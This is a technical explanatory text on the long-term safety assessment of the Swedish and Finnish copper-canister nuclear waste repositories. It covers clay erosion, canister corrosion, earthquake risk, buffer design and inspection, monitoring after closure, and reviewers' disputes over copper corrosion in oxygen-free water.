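Three of the six scenarios were classified as residual, and freezing was the clearest case. In the reference evolution, a temperature of −4 °C reaches 148 metres below ground, about a third of the way to the repository. With every uncertainty set to its worst value, it reaches 316 metres. SKB also modelled a glacial cycle with no ice sheet, sea, snow or vegetation to insulate the ground, in which −4 °C reached at most 268 metres. For it to reach 450 metres, the whole temperature curve for the last glacial cycle would have to be about 14 °C lower, but SKB estimates the curve's uncertainty at 6 °C. A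 climate that cold would also cover Forsmark with ice, which slows permafrost growth.

These results are reassuring for the lighter clay that SKB now accepts, which might begin to freeze at about −2.5 °C. In the worst case for the first glacial cycle, a temperature of −2 °C reaches a depth of 388 metres. Frost could go up to 37 metres deeper in later cycles, when the fuel no longer gives off much heat, but the buffer would still not freeze.

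To assess transformation of the buffer, SKB relied on a model of how fast montmorillonite turns into illite. If 30 percent of the montmorillonite turned into illite, the swelling pressure would still be above 1 MPa. According to the model, this much conversion would take more than a million years at 100 °C, and the hottest part of the buffer cools below 60 °C after about 200 years. Another model gives a much faster conversion, but its developers had to adjust it to explain why bentonite has survived in nature for so long.

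SKB had weaker grounds for excluding the other ways the clay could transform. It excluded strongly alkaline water by assuming that quality control would keep the wrong cement out of the repository, and stray iron by assuming that workers would clean each deposition hole. It had no quantitative model of how iron affects the clay, and could not rule out that iron from the insert would ruin the whole diffusion barrier. That could happen only after the copper had failed, so it would affect retardation but not containment.

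The isostatic load scenario is the most instructive, because SKB set it aside even though the load could exceed the criterion. In the reference evolution, the ice over Forsmark is at most 2,920 metres thick and the total load is 43.5 MPa, just under the limit of 45. SKB then considered the largest ice sheet of the past two million years, which was about 3,400 metres thick over Forsmark. The sum is

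30 (ice) + 4.5 (groundwater) + 15 (clay) = 49.5 MPa

Experiments suggest that the pressures of clay and water do not add up fully, which would reduce the load to about 47 MPa, still above the criterion. SKB therefore considered the strength of the canister itself. Calculations and pressure tests indicated that it would not collapse below about 90 MPa, and only a complete collapse would let radioactive material out. SKB's argument about local damage was weaker. It had shown a considerable margin at 45 MPa and inferred that the margin would be sufficient at 49.5 MPa, without having determined the limit for such damage.

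### From dilute water to bare copper

Advection is the buffer scenario that SKB could not rule out. It begins with water whose dissolved charge is below SR-Site's minimum of 4 millimoles per litre. This could be rainwater that seeped down during a long warm period, or meltwater from an ice sheet. SKB assumed, based on its models of groundwater flow and chemistry, that such water would be present a quarter of the time in the 2 percent of deposition holes with the highest flow, or about 120 holes. The future climate is the main uncertainty at this stage of the scenario.

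Clay then washes away where a fracture meets the hole. SKB's model gives the rate as

rate of loss = A · δ · v^0.41

where *δ* is the width of the fracture opening, *v* is the speed of the water in it, and *A* is a constant. The small exponent means that water flowing ten times faster removes only about 2.6 times as much clay. SKB took the speeds and widths from computer-generated fracture networks, each covering all 6,000 holes, and averaged the results over ten of them.

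SKB assumed that advection starts when a hole has lost 1,200 kilograms of clay. This is only about 5 percent of the clay in the hole, but the loss occurs around the fracture, so the density there falls too far for the clay to seal. If dilute water is present a quarter of the time, a hole would have to lose almost 5 grams in each year of dilute water to reach 1,200 kilograms in a million years. By comparison, water forcing channels through the clay before the clay has sealed could remove at most about 41 kilograms.

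On average, 0.6 holes reach advection within 100,000 years and 19, about 0.3 percent of the total, within a million years. The opening section's round figure of 1 percent is closer to the result for one of the less favourable fracture models below. SKB describes the erosion process as poorly understood. Debris from the clay might clog the fracture and slow the loss, or gravity might speed it up. In SR-Site, SKB argued that the effect of gravity was small or negligible. In 2022, SKB listed a model that covers sedimentation as well as erosion and corrosion.

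### From bare copper to a failed canister

Once water flows past the canister, it can deliver sulphide much faster than diffusion through intact clay. SKB assumed that the sulphide corrodes a band of copper 35 centimetres high and 47 millimetres thick that runs halfway round the canister. Corroding through this band takes about 1,900 moles of sulphide, according to the corrosion formula given earlier.

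Whether that much sulphide arrives within a million years depends on the groundwater's flow and its sulphide concentration, for which SKB had 46 values. At the average concentration, 0.005 moles per cubic metre, the copper would have to receive all the sulphide in 380,000 cubic metres of water, or 380 litres a year for a million years. At the highest, 0.12 moles per cubic metre, about 16 litres a year would be enough. SKB assigned each hole one of the 46 values at random and kept it constant for the million years, although concentrations would probably vary over that time.

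Under these assumptions, an average of 0.12 of the 6,000 canisters corrode through in a million years, so the chance of any such failure is at most 12 percent. Failures generally take several hundred thousand years, and in the central case there are none in the first 100,000 years.

SKB tested the result by changing its assumptions. The table gives the averages after a million years.

| Assumption | Holes with advection | Failed canisters |
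|---|---|---|
| **Central fracture model** | | |
| Central case | 19 | 0.12 |
| Advection starts after a loss of 600 kg | 70 | 0.15 |
| Advection starts after a loss of 2,400 kg | 5 | 0.10 |
| Erosion never stops | 222 | 0.16 |
| Wider fracture openings | 575 | 0.17 |
| Advection in every hole from the start | 6,000 | 0.18 |
| **Flow fully determined by fracture size** | | |
| SKB's erosion model | 68 | 0.57 |
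| Advection in every hole from the start | 6,000 | 0.86 |
| **Flow unrelated to fracture size** | | |
| SKB's erosion model | 279 | 0.65 |
| Advection in every hole from the start | 6,000 | 1.2 |

In the central fracture model, the number of holes with advection ranges from 5 to 6,000, but the number of failed canisters does not double. Corrosion is slower than erosion, so where enough water flows to corrode through a canister, it will usually have removed the clay long before. In most other holes, the canister would last a million years even without the clay. SKB can therefore put an upper limit on the effect of erosion without understanding erosion well.

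The choice of fracture model matters more. In the central model, larger fractures tend to carry more water, but with random variation. SKB considers this model the best match with observations at Forsmark, although it could not determine exactly how strongly fracture size and water flow are linked. The other two models are extremes and give about five times as many failures.

The estimated number of canister failures also depends heavily on the highest sulphide value, and on the assumption that such a concentration could persist in one place for hundreds of thousands of years. That value is ten times the second highest, and canisters fail only where a high concentration coincides with a high flow. If SKB removes the value, the average number of failures falls to 0.06. If SKB adds another value twice as high, the average rises to 0.21. If every deposition hole has the average concentration,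 no canister fails in any of the three fracture models.

Oxygen could also speed up corrosion, and its presence would violate another of the rock's criteria. It might reach the repository if the edge of a melting ice sheet stopped right above and drove oxygen-rich meltwater down into the rock. SKB put the chance of a stop lasting 1,000 years at about 1 percent over the million years. In its calculation, oxygen reached 31 holes. The worst-placed canister lost up to 6 millimetres of copper if its buffer had already eroded, and about 0.3 millimetres if the buffer was intact. SKB left oxygen out of the corrosion scenario because the damage was small and the event unlikely.

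### The risk from corrosion

Taking into account how rarely canisters fail, SKB calculated a peak dose of 0.2 microsieverts a year for the central case. With the 7 percent chance of harm per sievert used earlier, the annual risk is

0.07 × 0.0000002 = 0.000000014

or about 1 in 70 million. The limit is 1 in a million.

The 2022 assessment gives the same peak dose because SKB carried the corrosion results over from SR-Site and recalculated only selected cases with updated inputs, to show that the differences were too small to change the conclusions. By then SKB had doubled the minimum for dissolved charge, which means more kinds of groundwater could erode the clay. This need not change the risk much, because even advection in every deposition hole from the start would raise the average number of canister failures only to 0.18, if the flow and sulphide concentrations stayed the same.

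If every deposition hole had advection from the start, an average of 0.013 canisters would fail in the first 100,000 years in the central fracture model. The risk limit applies most strictly to this period.

### Failure after an earthquake

SKB estimates that rock slips after earthquakes would break an average of 0.078 canisters over a million years. Adding corrosion failures brings the average to about 0.2 failed canisters out of 6,000.

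The number of canisters at risk depends on how well workers find and avoid large fractures. In simulations, SKB's rule for rejecting holes caught more than 97 percent of the critical positions. The simulations modelled fractures as flat, infinitely thin discs. Real fractures have other features that reveal their size, so careful inspection might find some of the critical positions the rule missed.

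The frequency of large earthquakes is the greatest uncertainty. SKB used the highest estimate it considered relevant and assumed that every earthquake occurs on the fault zone that threatens the most canisters. It also allowed for two large earthquakes on the same fault, with both slips pushing the canister in the same direction. SKB counts any slip of more than 5 centimetres as a failure, although the calculations suggest that a canister would often survive 10 centimetres.

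SKB considered this failure too unlikely to include in its main scenario, which follows the reference evolution, but still counted it in the risk, with no reduction for the pessimistic assumptions. An earthquake could also break a canister much earlier than corrosion would, so Lindgren and Marsic list a separate calculation for early failures.

For each type of failure, SKB reports average doses no more than a tenth of the level that corresponds to the limit. Added together, they would be no more than a fifth of that level.

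### When several things go wrong at once

Some combinations are less dangerous than they seem. Erosion makes a rock slip less harmful, as noted earlier. A thick ice sheet presses fractures together and stabilizes them, so the highest isostatic load should not coincide with a large slip. Corrosion thins the copper, but the iron insert bears most of the load.

One combination that does make matters worse is a slip that breaks a canister, followed by erosion of the clay around it, which may let radioactive material out faster. The two events are linked, because large fractures are more likely both to slip far and to carry a lot of water. Multiplying their separate probabilities would therefore underestimate the danger, and SKB calculates the doses for this combination separately.

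### What the scheme adds to a single calculation

SKB could in principle combine everything in one probabilistic model. The model would draw random values for the climate, clay, water flow and earthquakes many thousands of times and average the resulting doses. SKB does use such calculations within its scenarios, and ran 6,916 sets of input values for shear failure, for example.

But a model of this kind can only produce failures that someone has built into it. When analysts start from a frozen buffer or a crushed canister and work backwards, they have to look for causes that the reference evolution does not contain, such as an ice sheet thicker than the last one. They can still miss something, because they rely on the same catalogue of processes.

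A single model would also need a probability for every possible rate of clay erosion, and nobody knows enough to assign them. SKB instead calculated how many canisters would fail with no erosion and with advection everywhere from the start. The two results differ little, which is more informative than an average based on guesses. This also suggests that better data on water flow and sulphide would improve the estimate more than a better erosion model.

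Averages can also be misleading when the timing is uncertain. Suppose a canister is certain to fail and will then give someone 10 microsieverts a year for 1,000 years. If the date is known, the average dose in those years is 10 microsieverts a year. If the failure could occur at any time in a period of 100,000 years, the average for any one year is about 0.1 microsieverts. The calculated risk is a hundred times lower because the date is unknown. Specialists call this risk dilution, and SKB discusses it separately when it adds up the risk. SKB also calculates the dose from a canister that fails at a fixed time, which avoids the problem.

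### Can SKB explain away a missed criterion?

A sceptic might object that a limit means little if SKB, which set it, can fail to meet it and still argue that the repository is safe. SKB has a strong interest in a favourable answer and has models that can produce one.

When a criterion is not met, SKB must calculate the consequences and include them in the risk, which has to stay below a limit set by SSM. For clay erosion, SKB accepted that the clay would fail in some deposition holes, calculated the resulting dose and included it in the total risk. Missing the criterion meant more work for SKB and did not excuse it from any requirement. Treating each criterion as an absolute limit could even be worse for safety, because it would give SKB a reason to choose looser criteria.

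This answer applies only to scenarios that SKB labels "less probable". Scenarios it labels "residual" add nothing to the total risk, and without a numerical threshold, the choice of label depends largely on SKB's judgement. The main concern is the isostatic load, because SKB found a load above its criterion and still counted the risk as zero. That conclusion is reasonable given the margin before collapse. But a reviewer who looked only at the total risk would not know that SKB had made this decision, or how much depends on clean deposition holes and the right cement.

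SKB publishes calculations for some of the failures it has ruled out. Lindgren and Marsic list cases in which isostatic load crushes one canister, or all of them, after 10,000 or 100,000 years. These calculations estimate how much harm would follow if SKB were wrong, but not how likely that is. The later requirement of 50 MPa gives firmer assurance about isostatic load, because designers must now show that the canister can bear the load from the thickest ice SKB expects.

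## Which indicators can be measured, and when?

SKB and Posiva can measure only some of the values they compare with their criteria, and most of those only before clay surrounds a canister. During the decades of operation, staff can monitor the rock and groundwater from tunnels and boreholes. After the repository is closed, they have to calculate nearly every value.

| Period | What people can observe | What they have to calculate |
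|---|---|---|
| Before installation | Copper thickness, flaws in welds and inserts, density and composition of the clay, fractures and water inflow in each hole | How all of these will change |
| Operation | Groundwater chemistry and pressure, rock temperature and movement, the behaviour of clay in test holes | The state of the clay and copper around the fuel |
| After closure | Groundwater and ground movement, from the surface, for as long as anyone continues | Remaining copper, clay lost to erosion, ice load, rock slip, dose |

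Buffer temperature is unusual among the indicators because it peaks within the first few decades, while the repository is still open. An instrumented test can therefore show directly whether the buffer stays below 100 °C.

Corrosion, at the other extreme, is very slow. In the earlier example with intact clay, the copper lost 1.7 millimetres in a million years, or less than a fifth of a micrometre in a century. Today, a canister that will fail after several hundred thousand years because dilute water will eventually wash away its clay looks the same as its neighbours.

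### From a safety function to a block of clay

SKB and Posiva's joint report of 2017 links what must hold in the distant future to what an inspector can check now. It does this through a series of requirements, each more specific and easier to inspect than the one before.

| Step | What it contains | Example for the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety function | The role of a part, in words | Limit advection |
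| Performance target | A value that must hold throughout the assessment period | Hydraulic conductivity below 10⁻¹² metres per second |
| Design requirement | A property that the part must have when installed | For MX-80 clay, an average dry density of 1,453 to 1,558 kilograms per cubic metre |
| Design specification | Instructions for making and installing the part | Weight, size and water content of each block |
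| As-built record | What the inspectors found | Mass of clay and volume of the hole |

Designers start with the hydraulic conductivity required of the bentonite buffer after 100,000 years and work back to the density and mass needed to achieve it. Anyone assessing a finished deposition hole works in the opposite direction, using the recorded mass to estimate the density, then the conductivity, and finally the conductivity after 100,000 years. Inspectors can verify only the mass, so the other estimates depend on laboratory tests and models.

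The companies needed several attempts to write requirements that someone can check. SKB's early *Design premises KBS-3V repository report* used the results of SR-Can to set requirements for designers. Posiva's 2012 performance targets for the buffer were mostly qualitative, such as limiting microbial activity. The main number in the lower-level specifications was a density of 2,000 kilograms per cubic metre for saturated clay. But the clay is not saturated when workers install it. Dry density is more practical because it does not change when water fills the pores, as long as the clay's volume stays constant.

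### Requirements at installation leave room for decay

Because a performance target, or criterion in SKB's terms, has to hold for the whole assessment period, a design requirement must include whatever the part may lose after installation:

value at installation ≥ criterion + greatest expected loss

The copper thickness only has to stay above zero, so the allowance for deterioration is the full five centimetres. For the clay's swelling pressure, the allowance is the difference between the 3 MPa required after saturation and the 1 MPa required in the long term. The limit on hydraulic conductivity is the same at both times, and the allowance consists of extra clay.

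Some properties need only one of the two limits. Pyrite in the buffer has only a design requirement, as explained earlier. The salt content of the groundwater has a criterion but no design requirement, because SKB does not install the groundwater and could influence its salt content only by choosing the site and the depth.

A part can therefore violate a design requirement and still perform its safety function. If an inspector found that a large area of a copper shell was only 38 millimetres thick, SKB would have to reject the shell or justify an exception, although the copper might well outlast the assessment period. The opposite error is harder to detect because inspectors can measure the copper's thickness at installation but not how much will later corrode. If the corrosion has been underestimated, a shell can pass every inspection and still fail too early.

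### How much clay goes into a hole?

The calculation for the buffer starts with the hydraulic conductivity limit, which gives a lowest acceptable dry density for each clay. The tests of swelling pressure and strength described earlier give further limits on density, and the strictest limits define the acceptable range. SKB also uses swelling pressure and hydraulic conductivity as quality control parameters when it buys bentonite.

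For MX-80, swelling pressure determines both ends of the range. Clay at the lower end meets the conductivity limit, so the need to limit advection, the most important concern for the buffer, does not determine how much clay a hole needs.

The mass follows from the density and the volume. In SKB's example design, the buffer fills about 15 cubic metres around, above and below the canister:

- lowest mass: 1,453 × 15 ≈ 21,800 kilograms of dry clay
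- highest mass: 1,558 × 15 ≈ 23,400 kilograms

The design has 23,200 kilograms, of which blocks make up 21,100 and pellets 2,100. (The 25 tonnes mentioned earlier include clay in a widened part at the top of the hole, which counts as backfill.) That gives a dry density of 1,547. With the conversion formula from the section on clay and rock, the saturated density is

1,547 + 1,000 × (1 − 1,547 / 2,780) ≈ 1,991 kilograms per cubic metre

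The buffer's density is close to the upper limit. Another 160 kilograms of clay in the deposition hole would be too much, while 1,400 kilograms less would still be enough. SKB chose a high density partly because the buffer will swell up into the tunnel. If it rose by 17.5 centimetres and the clay spread out evenly, the dry density would drop to about 1,505 kg/m³, still within the range.

However, a hole that had lost 1,200 kilograms of clay around one fracture would still have an average density above the minimum for installation, even though that loss is enough for advection to start in SKB's erosion model.

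Inspectors work with single blocks. *Designed Buffer Components for Finnish KBS-3V Concept* (Juvankoski, Holt and Rantamäki, 2014) describes what Posiva planned to check. One of Posiva's ring-shaped blocks is 1,650 millimetres across and 960 millimetres high, with a 1,070-millimetre hole for the canister. Its volume is 1.19 cubic metres, so at the specified density of 2,050 kilograms per cubic metre, including water, it weighs about 2,440 kilograms.

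The inspector also needs the water content to calculate the block's dry density. The specification is 17 kilograms of water for every 100 kilograms of dry clay, so the block contains 2,440 / 1.17 ≈ 2,085 kilograms of dry clay, and its dry density is about 1,750 kg/m³. When the block gets wet, it swells into the gaps and mixes with the much lighter pellets. The average dry density around the canister is then about 1,570 kg/m³, which corresponds to the saturated density of 1,999 kg/m³ that Juvankoski and colleagues report.

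That figure implies a mineral density of 2,750 kilograms per cubic metre. With SKB's value of 2,780, the result would be 2,005. The difference is small, but it is more than a tenth of the 50 kilograms per cubic metre by which Posiva allowed the density to deviate from its target.

The size of the hole affects the saturated density around the canister more than the blocks do. Posiva accepts a variation of 20 kilograms per cubic metre in the blocks' density and one percentage point in their water content, and each changes the blocks' dry density by about 1 percent. The hole may be 1,745 to 1,800 millimetres in diameter. The pellet-filled gap may vary from 25 to 75 millimetres, so the saturated density could range from 1,964 to 2,039 kilograms per cubic metre. Posiva therefore has to measure every hole as carefully as it weighs the blocks.

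Juvankoski and colleagues also simulated how these variations combine. They expected fewer than 4 of 4,500 holes to exceed 2,050 kilograms per cubic metre around the canister, and fewer than 5 to fall below 1,950. Directly above and below the canister, the density could reach 2,054, slightly over the limit. They accepted this because the clay there may later swell upwards or erode.

The same design would contain too much clay under the newer requirements, because they set a lower cap on swelling pressure. Its average dry density is about 1,597 kg/m³, above the maximum of 1,558 kg/m³ that SKB now gives for MX-80. For the canisters from the first two Olkiluoto reactors, Posiva would have to leave out roughly 570 kilograms of clay per hole.

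### Inspecting the welds

The lid weld is the hardest part of the canister to inspect, because the canister already contains highly radioactive fuel and operators have to work by remote control. SKB uses friction stir welding, in which a rotating tool softens and mixes the copper without melting it.

SKB's *Non-destructive testing of canister components and welds* (2014) describes three techniques for finding flaws in the canister welds. Phased array ultrasonics sends sound into the copper from many small elements, timed to steer the beam, and flaws reflect some of the sound. Digital X-ray images show where there is less metal. In eddy current testing, a coil induces electric currents in the copper, and flaws near the surface disturb them.

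Ultrasonic and X-ray inspection complement each other, since a thin crack may reflect sound well but barely show up in an X-ray image. SKB had to make sure that the ultrasonic method worked despite variations in the copper's grain size. It also changed the shape of the lids to make them easier to inspect. Tests with a liquid that seeps into surface cracks revealed folds left by forging in several lids.

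The relevant limit is on the thickness of sound copper. Under the minimums given earlier, flaws and other thinning may together reduce the sound copper in a 50-millimetre shell by up to 10 millimetres, or 15 millimetres in places.

Whether a bad canister gets through depends on how often serious flaws occur and how often the inspection finds them. Ronneteg, Cederqvist and colleagues (2006) studied both. The expected number of missed canisters is

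N · f · (1 − p)

where *N* is the number of canisters, *f* is the share with a serious flaw, and *p* is the chance of detecting it. If one weld in a thousand had a serious flaw and the inspectors found 90 percent of these, they would miss an average of 0.6 in 6,000 canisters. These are invented figures, but they show why *p* matters. SKB expects only about 0.2 canisters to fail from corrosion and earthquakes in a million years. (A canister with a missed flaw need not leak, of course, since there may be plenty of sound copper behind it.)

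Estimating *p* is difficult when the factory makes good parts, because there are few real defects to test the inspection system on. SKB (2008) had this problem when it assessed its ultrasonic system. Investigators can make or simulate flaws, but an artificial flaw may be easier to find than a natural one.

Two questions in SSM's file on the licence application raise further problems. The first is whether SKB considered human error when it estimated the chance of missing a defective canister, and the second is why it set the acceptance limit for weld flaws above the largest flaw it expected. A flaw between these two sizes would pass, even though it would suggest that the welding had gone wrong. SKB's limit is defensible if it is based on how much copper the canister needs, but SKB would then also need a lower limit that triggers an investigation.

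### Accepting or rejecting a hole

The rock is the only barrier the companies cannot manufacture to specification, so they control its quality by choosing where to put the canisters. As shown earlier, this choice greatly reduces the calculated dose.

Holes should avoid large fractures, but nobody can see how far a fracture extends from inside a hole. In SR-Site, SKB therefore used the fracture's visible trace as a substitute for its size. If a fracture ran all the way round the tunnel, SKB rejected any hole that the fracture would cross if it continued in the same plane. If a fracture crossed five or more holes, SKB rejected those holes too.

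This rule rejects nearly all the critical positions, but also many harmless ones, because a fracture only slightly larger than the tunnel can run all the way round it. Geologists could keep some of these positions if they could show that the fracture ends nearby.

Water inflow is easier to measure. Posiva's limit is 0.1 litres a minute for each hole. In SR-Site, SKB instead set a limit of 150 cubic metres on the total inflow to each hole before the buffer is saturated, so that the water would wash away no more than 100 kilograms of clay. At a constant 0.1 litres a minute, a hole would reach this total in just under three years. Saturation can take much longer, but the inflow should drop once workers have filled and sealed the tunnel, because the water no longer drains into an open space.

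Measured inflow is an imperfect guide to how water will flow long after closure. Open tunnels draw in water from directions it would not come from once the repository is closed, and cement injected to seal fractures can reduce the inflow to a hole. A dry hole is still a good sign, but inflow measurements do not replace the flow model.

The hole must also have the right shape. Under Posiva's 2014 rules, its cross-section could be at most 5.8 percent larger than planned at any depth, even after rock had broken off the wall. The bottom could slope by no more than a millimetre from one side to the other, to keep the stack of blocks upright.

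SKB plans to fill rejected holes with clay blocks and pellets. In each tunnel, workers will start with the drier accepted holes, where the buffer swells slowly. They will leave the wetter ones empty until they are ready to backfill the tunnel above, because otherwise the buffer could swell upwards before anything is in place to hold it down.

### Monitoring while the repository is open

Posiva has monitored Olkiluoto since before it began to excavate Onkalo in 2004. Its programme covers rock movements, the surface environment, and the pressure, flow and chemistry of groundwater. Posiva later extended the programme to the engineered barriers. SKB has monitored groundwater, chemistry and ecosystems at Forsmark since its site investigations in the 2000s, and will add measurements in the tunnels when it starts to excavate.

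Several of the rock's indicators can be checked by sampling the groundwater, including its sulphide content, its pH and the total charge of its positive ions. Samples taken before excavation are especially valuable because later ones partly reflect the construction work. Tunnels drain the rock and can pull fresh water down from the surface or salty water up from below.

Monitoring can also change later disposal plans. If sulphide concentrations were higher than expected in one part of the rock, the company could leave that part empty. Finland plans to continue disposal until the 2120s, so the company would have time to apply such findings to later tunnels and to the safety case updates that the licence requires.

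For the buffer, both companies rely mainly on full-scale tests in which electric heaters replace the fuel and sensors in the clay measure temperature, moisture and pressure. By 2002, SKB had placed five canisters in two such tests at its Äspö laboratory. One was the Canister Retrieval Test, which SKB dug up in 2006. The other, the Prototype Repository, eventually had six canisters in a backfilled tunnel, and SKB opened the section with the last two in 2011. Posiva started a test with two canisters in Onkalo in 2018.

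These tests show whether the buffer heats up, takes in water and swells roughly as the models predict. Digging up the clay lets the team cut out hundreds of samples and map the density, which sensors cannot do. In both Swedish tests, the clay had swollen and filled the gaps, which supports SKB's claim that the buffer seals itself. But the clay was still denser near the canister than near the rock, so an average density for the hole does not describe every part of it.

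A test of ten or twenty years covers the hottest period and, in a wet deposition hole, much of the buffer's saturation, but it cannot reproduce a glacial cycle or the slow saturation of the buffer in the driest holes.

### Should anyone monitor the repository after closure?

Supporters of monitoring after closure argue that it would be reckless to bury something so dangerous and then stop monitoring it. Sensors near the canisters might show that the clay was staying dry or that the pressure was too low while people could still retrieve the fuel. Monitoring could also reassure nearby residents who do not want to rely on models alone.

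One objection is that the instruments could harm the repository. A cable from a deposition hole has to pass through the clay and the tunnel plug, and water might flow along it. Sensors also introduce foreign materials into the buffer. Wireless sensors avoid the cable but need a power supply, and their signals weaken in wet clay and rock. Boreholes from the surface cause similar problems, and SKB has already had to study how best to seal the many investigation boreholes at Forsmark.

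Sensors in hot, wet clay under high pressure will probably fail within decades, and nobody can replace them without disturbing the buffer. An abnormal reading could then mean that either the buffer or the sensor had failed. Digging up a canister to find out would expose workers to risks and damage barriers that were probably sound.

How much monitoring could reveal depends on the kind of fault. If a share *f* of all holes has a fault that a sensor would recognise, the chance that at least one of *n* instrumented holes, chosen at random, has it is

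1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With ten instrumented holes, the chance that at least one has the fault is 99.9 percent if half of all holes have it, but less than 10 percent if one in a hundred does. Monitoring is therefore good at finding mistakes that affect the whole repository, such as clay that does not swell as expected, but it is likely to miss the rare holes with unfavourable conditions that account for most of the risk SKB calculates. Widespread mistakes would also show up in a test hole without fuel, where sensors do no harm.

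Finnish law does not prohibit monitoring, but STUK's *Guide YVL D.5, Disposal of nuclear waste* explains that under the Nuclear Energy Act, companies must plan disposal so that long-term safety does not depend on surveillance of the site. Sweden likewise requires passive barriers, and a company that wants to make monitoring easier must analyse how this would affect safety.

The rule makes sense given how long the fuel stays dangerous. No institution can promise to monitor the repository for 100,000 years, and a safety case that depended on monitoring would fail if people lost interest, ran out of money or fought a war. Measurements from the surface, such as groundwater samples and earthquake records, seem worth continuing for as long as someone is willing to pay for them. They are unlikely to detect a single leaking canister early, but stopping them at any time would not make the repository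 less safe.

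## Did reviewers accept the functions and their limits?

Reviewers in both countries accepted safety functions as a sound way to organise the analysis. They objected mainly to the science behind some of the numbers, and the longest dispute was over whether SKB had overlooked a way for copper to corrode.

### Could SKB have missed a process?

SKB accepts that nobody can prove its list of functions complete, but it expects a newly discovered process to fall under an existing function and require at most a new indicator. For example, if chemists found another substance that attacks copper, SKB could use that substance's concentration in the groundwater as the new indicator.

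That keeps the list of functions stable, but it does nothing to limit the dose. An overlooked process could break far more canisters than the 0.2 that SKB expects. In SKB's 2022 calculations with every canister failed from the start and the buffer intact, the peak dose was up to 216 microsieverts a year, compared with a limit of 14. If *p* is the probability that some unknown process destroys all the canisters early, the expected dose from it could be as high as

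p × 216 microsieverts a year

With *p* at 1 percent, the dose is about 2 microsieverts, or ten times the peak dose from corrosion in SKB's main calculation. At 6.5 percent, it would reach the limit by itself. These figures are probably too high, because a real process would take time and would not open every canister at once. They still help explain why reviewers spent so long on a single chemical reaction.

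### Does copper corrode in water without oxygen?

According to standard chemistry, copper barely reacts with pure water. The reaction would be

2 Cu + H₂O → Cu₂O + H₂

and it stops once the hydrogen reaches a certain pressure. In bars (one bar is about atmospheric pressure), that pressure is

p(H₂) = exp(−ΔG / RT)

where *ΔG* is the energy the reaction needs, about 87,000 joules per mole at 73 °C, *R* is the gas constant, 8.314, and *T* is the temperature in kelvins. The result is about 10⁻¹³ bar. Deep groundwater contains far more hydrogen than that, so the reaction should stop almost before it starts.

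In 1986 Gunnar Hultqvist, a corrosion researcher at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, reported that copper in pure, oxygen-free water gave off measurable hydrogen. Two other groups looked for the hydrogen over the next three years and found none.

Hultqvist, Peter Szakálos and Gunnar Wikmark reopened the question in 2007 by publishing new measurements. They enclosed copper and water behind a palladium membrane, which lets hydrogen through but holds back other gases, and measured the hydrogen pressure on the far side. At around 70 °C, the pressure rose to roughly a thousandth of a bar, some ten billion times the expected value.

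In 2009 Hultqvist and his colleagues described copper that had stood in water in sealed glass flasks for 15 years. Hydrogen could escape through the palladium seal on one flask but not through the platinum seal on another. Only the copper in the flask with the palladium seal had visibly corroded. This was probably the critics' best evidence. Oxygen leaking in could also have corroded the copper, but a leak should have affected both flasks. Others may have seen no corrosion because the reaction would soon have stopped if the hydrogen could not escape.

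The critics also had an answer to the thermodynamic objection. The calculation above assumes that the copper turns into ordinary copper oxide. If it formed another compound, perhaps one containing hydrogen, the equilibrium pressure could be much higher.

SSM commissioned its own experiment from Studsvik, a Swedish nuclear technology company, which also detected hydrogen in 2011. The result made the KTH measurements harder to dismiss as a mistake, but it did not show that the hydrogen came from corrosion. Copper contains some hydrogen from its manufacture, and steel equipment can release more.

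SKB then paid for experiments at Uppsala University, where researchers carefully cleaned the copper, kept it in pure water at about 50 °C for months, and accounted for hydrogen from the apparatus. They found no continuing corrosion, and no hydrogen that they couldn't attribute to other sources. This is strong evidence for SKB's position, because corrosion on the scale the critics proposed should leave a matching amount of corroded copper. Nobody has identified a copper compound stable enough to account for the pressures measured at KTH. The results of the 15-year flask experiment are still hard to reconcile with these findings, but few people are in a position to repeat it.

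The Nuclear Energy Agency's *The Post-Closure Radiological Safety Case for a Spent Fuel Repository in Sweden* (2012), an international review of SR-Site requested by the Swedish government, gives the consensus of ten specialists with no ties to SKB or Posiva. They found nothing "missing or amiss" at that stage of licensing, but wrote that the discussion of copper corrosion in oxygen-free water "must be resolved", because SKB's calculations might not apply if the copper reacted in a different way or in different proportions than SKB assumed. The two statements are compatible because SKB had identified the process and planned to study it.

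### How much copper could be lost?

SKB also argued that the repository could tolerate the reaction even if the critics were right. Corrosion could continue only as fast as hydrogen left the copper surface, and the clay would slow the hydrogen just as it slows sulphide.

The earlier sulphide example gives a rough estimate. At a thousandth of a bar, water holds about 0.0008 moles of hydrogen per cubic metre, a twelfth or so of the sulphide concentration in that example. Each hydrogen molecule that leaves corresponds to two corroded copper atoms, as each sulphide ion does. If hydrogen moved through the clay at the same speed as sulphide, the copper would lose about

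1.7 × 0.0008 / 0.01 ≈ 0.14 millimetres

in a million years. Hydrogen probably moves faster, but even at ten times the speed the loss would be 1.4 millimetres out of nearly 50.

Where the clay has washed away, flowing water could remove the hydrogen more quickly. In SKB's corrosion scenario, the copper fails after about 1,900 moles of sulphide have reached one exposed band. Some 2,400 litres of water would have to pass the canister each year to carry away as many moles of hydrogen within a million years. At the average sulphide concentration, 380 litres a year would bring enough sulphide to do the same damage. The disputed reaction would therefore be a smaller threat than the sulphide corrosion SKB already includes.

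The estimate has two weak points. Microbes near the canister might consume hydrogen and keep the reaction going, and some of the hydrogen might enter the copper instead of the clay and make the copper brittle. Szakálos and other critics thought several such mechanisms together could destroy canisters within about a thousand years. A calculation for one reaction in pure water can't settle that, and the dispute gradually shifted to how groundwater, stress and radiation might affect the copper.

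### The environmental court's five questions

SKB needed approval under both nuclear and environmental law, and on 23 January 2018 the two reviewers reached different conclusions. SSM recommended that the government grant the licence. The Land and Environment Court in Nacka accepted much of SKB's case, including the choice of site, but it listed five uncertainties and advised the government not to approve the repository unless SKB provided more evidence about the canister.

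| The court's concern | What might happen | Function at risk | Would the thickness of the copper reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrosion in oxygen-free water | The copper slowly gets thinner | Corrosion barrier | Yes |
| Pitting caused by sulphide | Narrow holes grow into the copper | Corrosion barrier | Only at the thinnest point, as the average hardly changes |
| Stress corrosion cracking caused by sulphide | Cracks grow where the metal is under tension | Corrosion barrier, resistance to load | Hardly, because a crack removes very little metal |
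| Hydrogen embrittlement | The copper tears instead of stretching | Resistance to isostatic and shear load | No |
| Radiation from the fuel | It worsens pitting, cracking or embrittlement | Any of these | Only in part |

The court also asked about the "sauna effect" in connection with pitting and cracking. In a dry deposition hole, heat from the fuel might evaporate water near the canister and leave concentrated salt behind.

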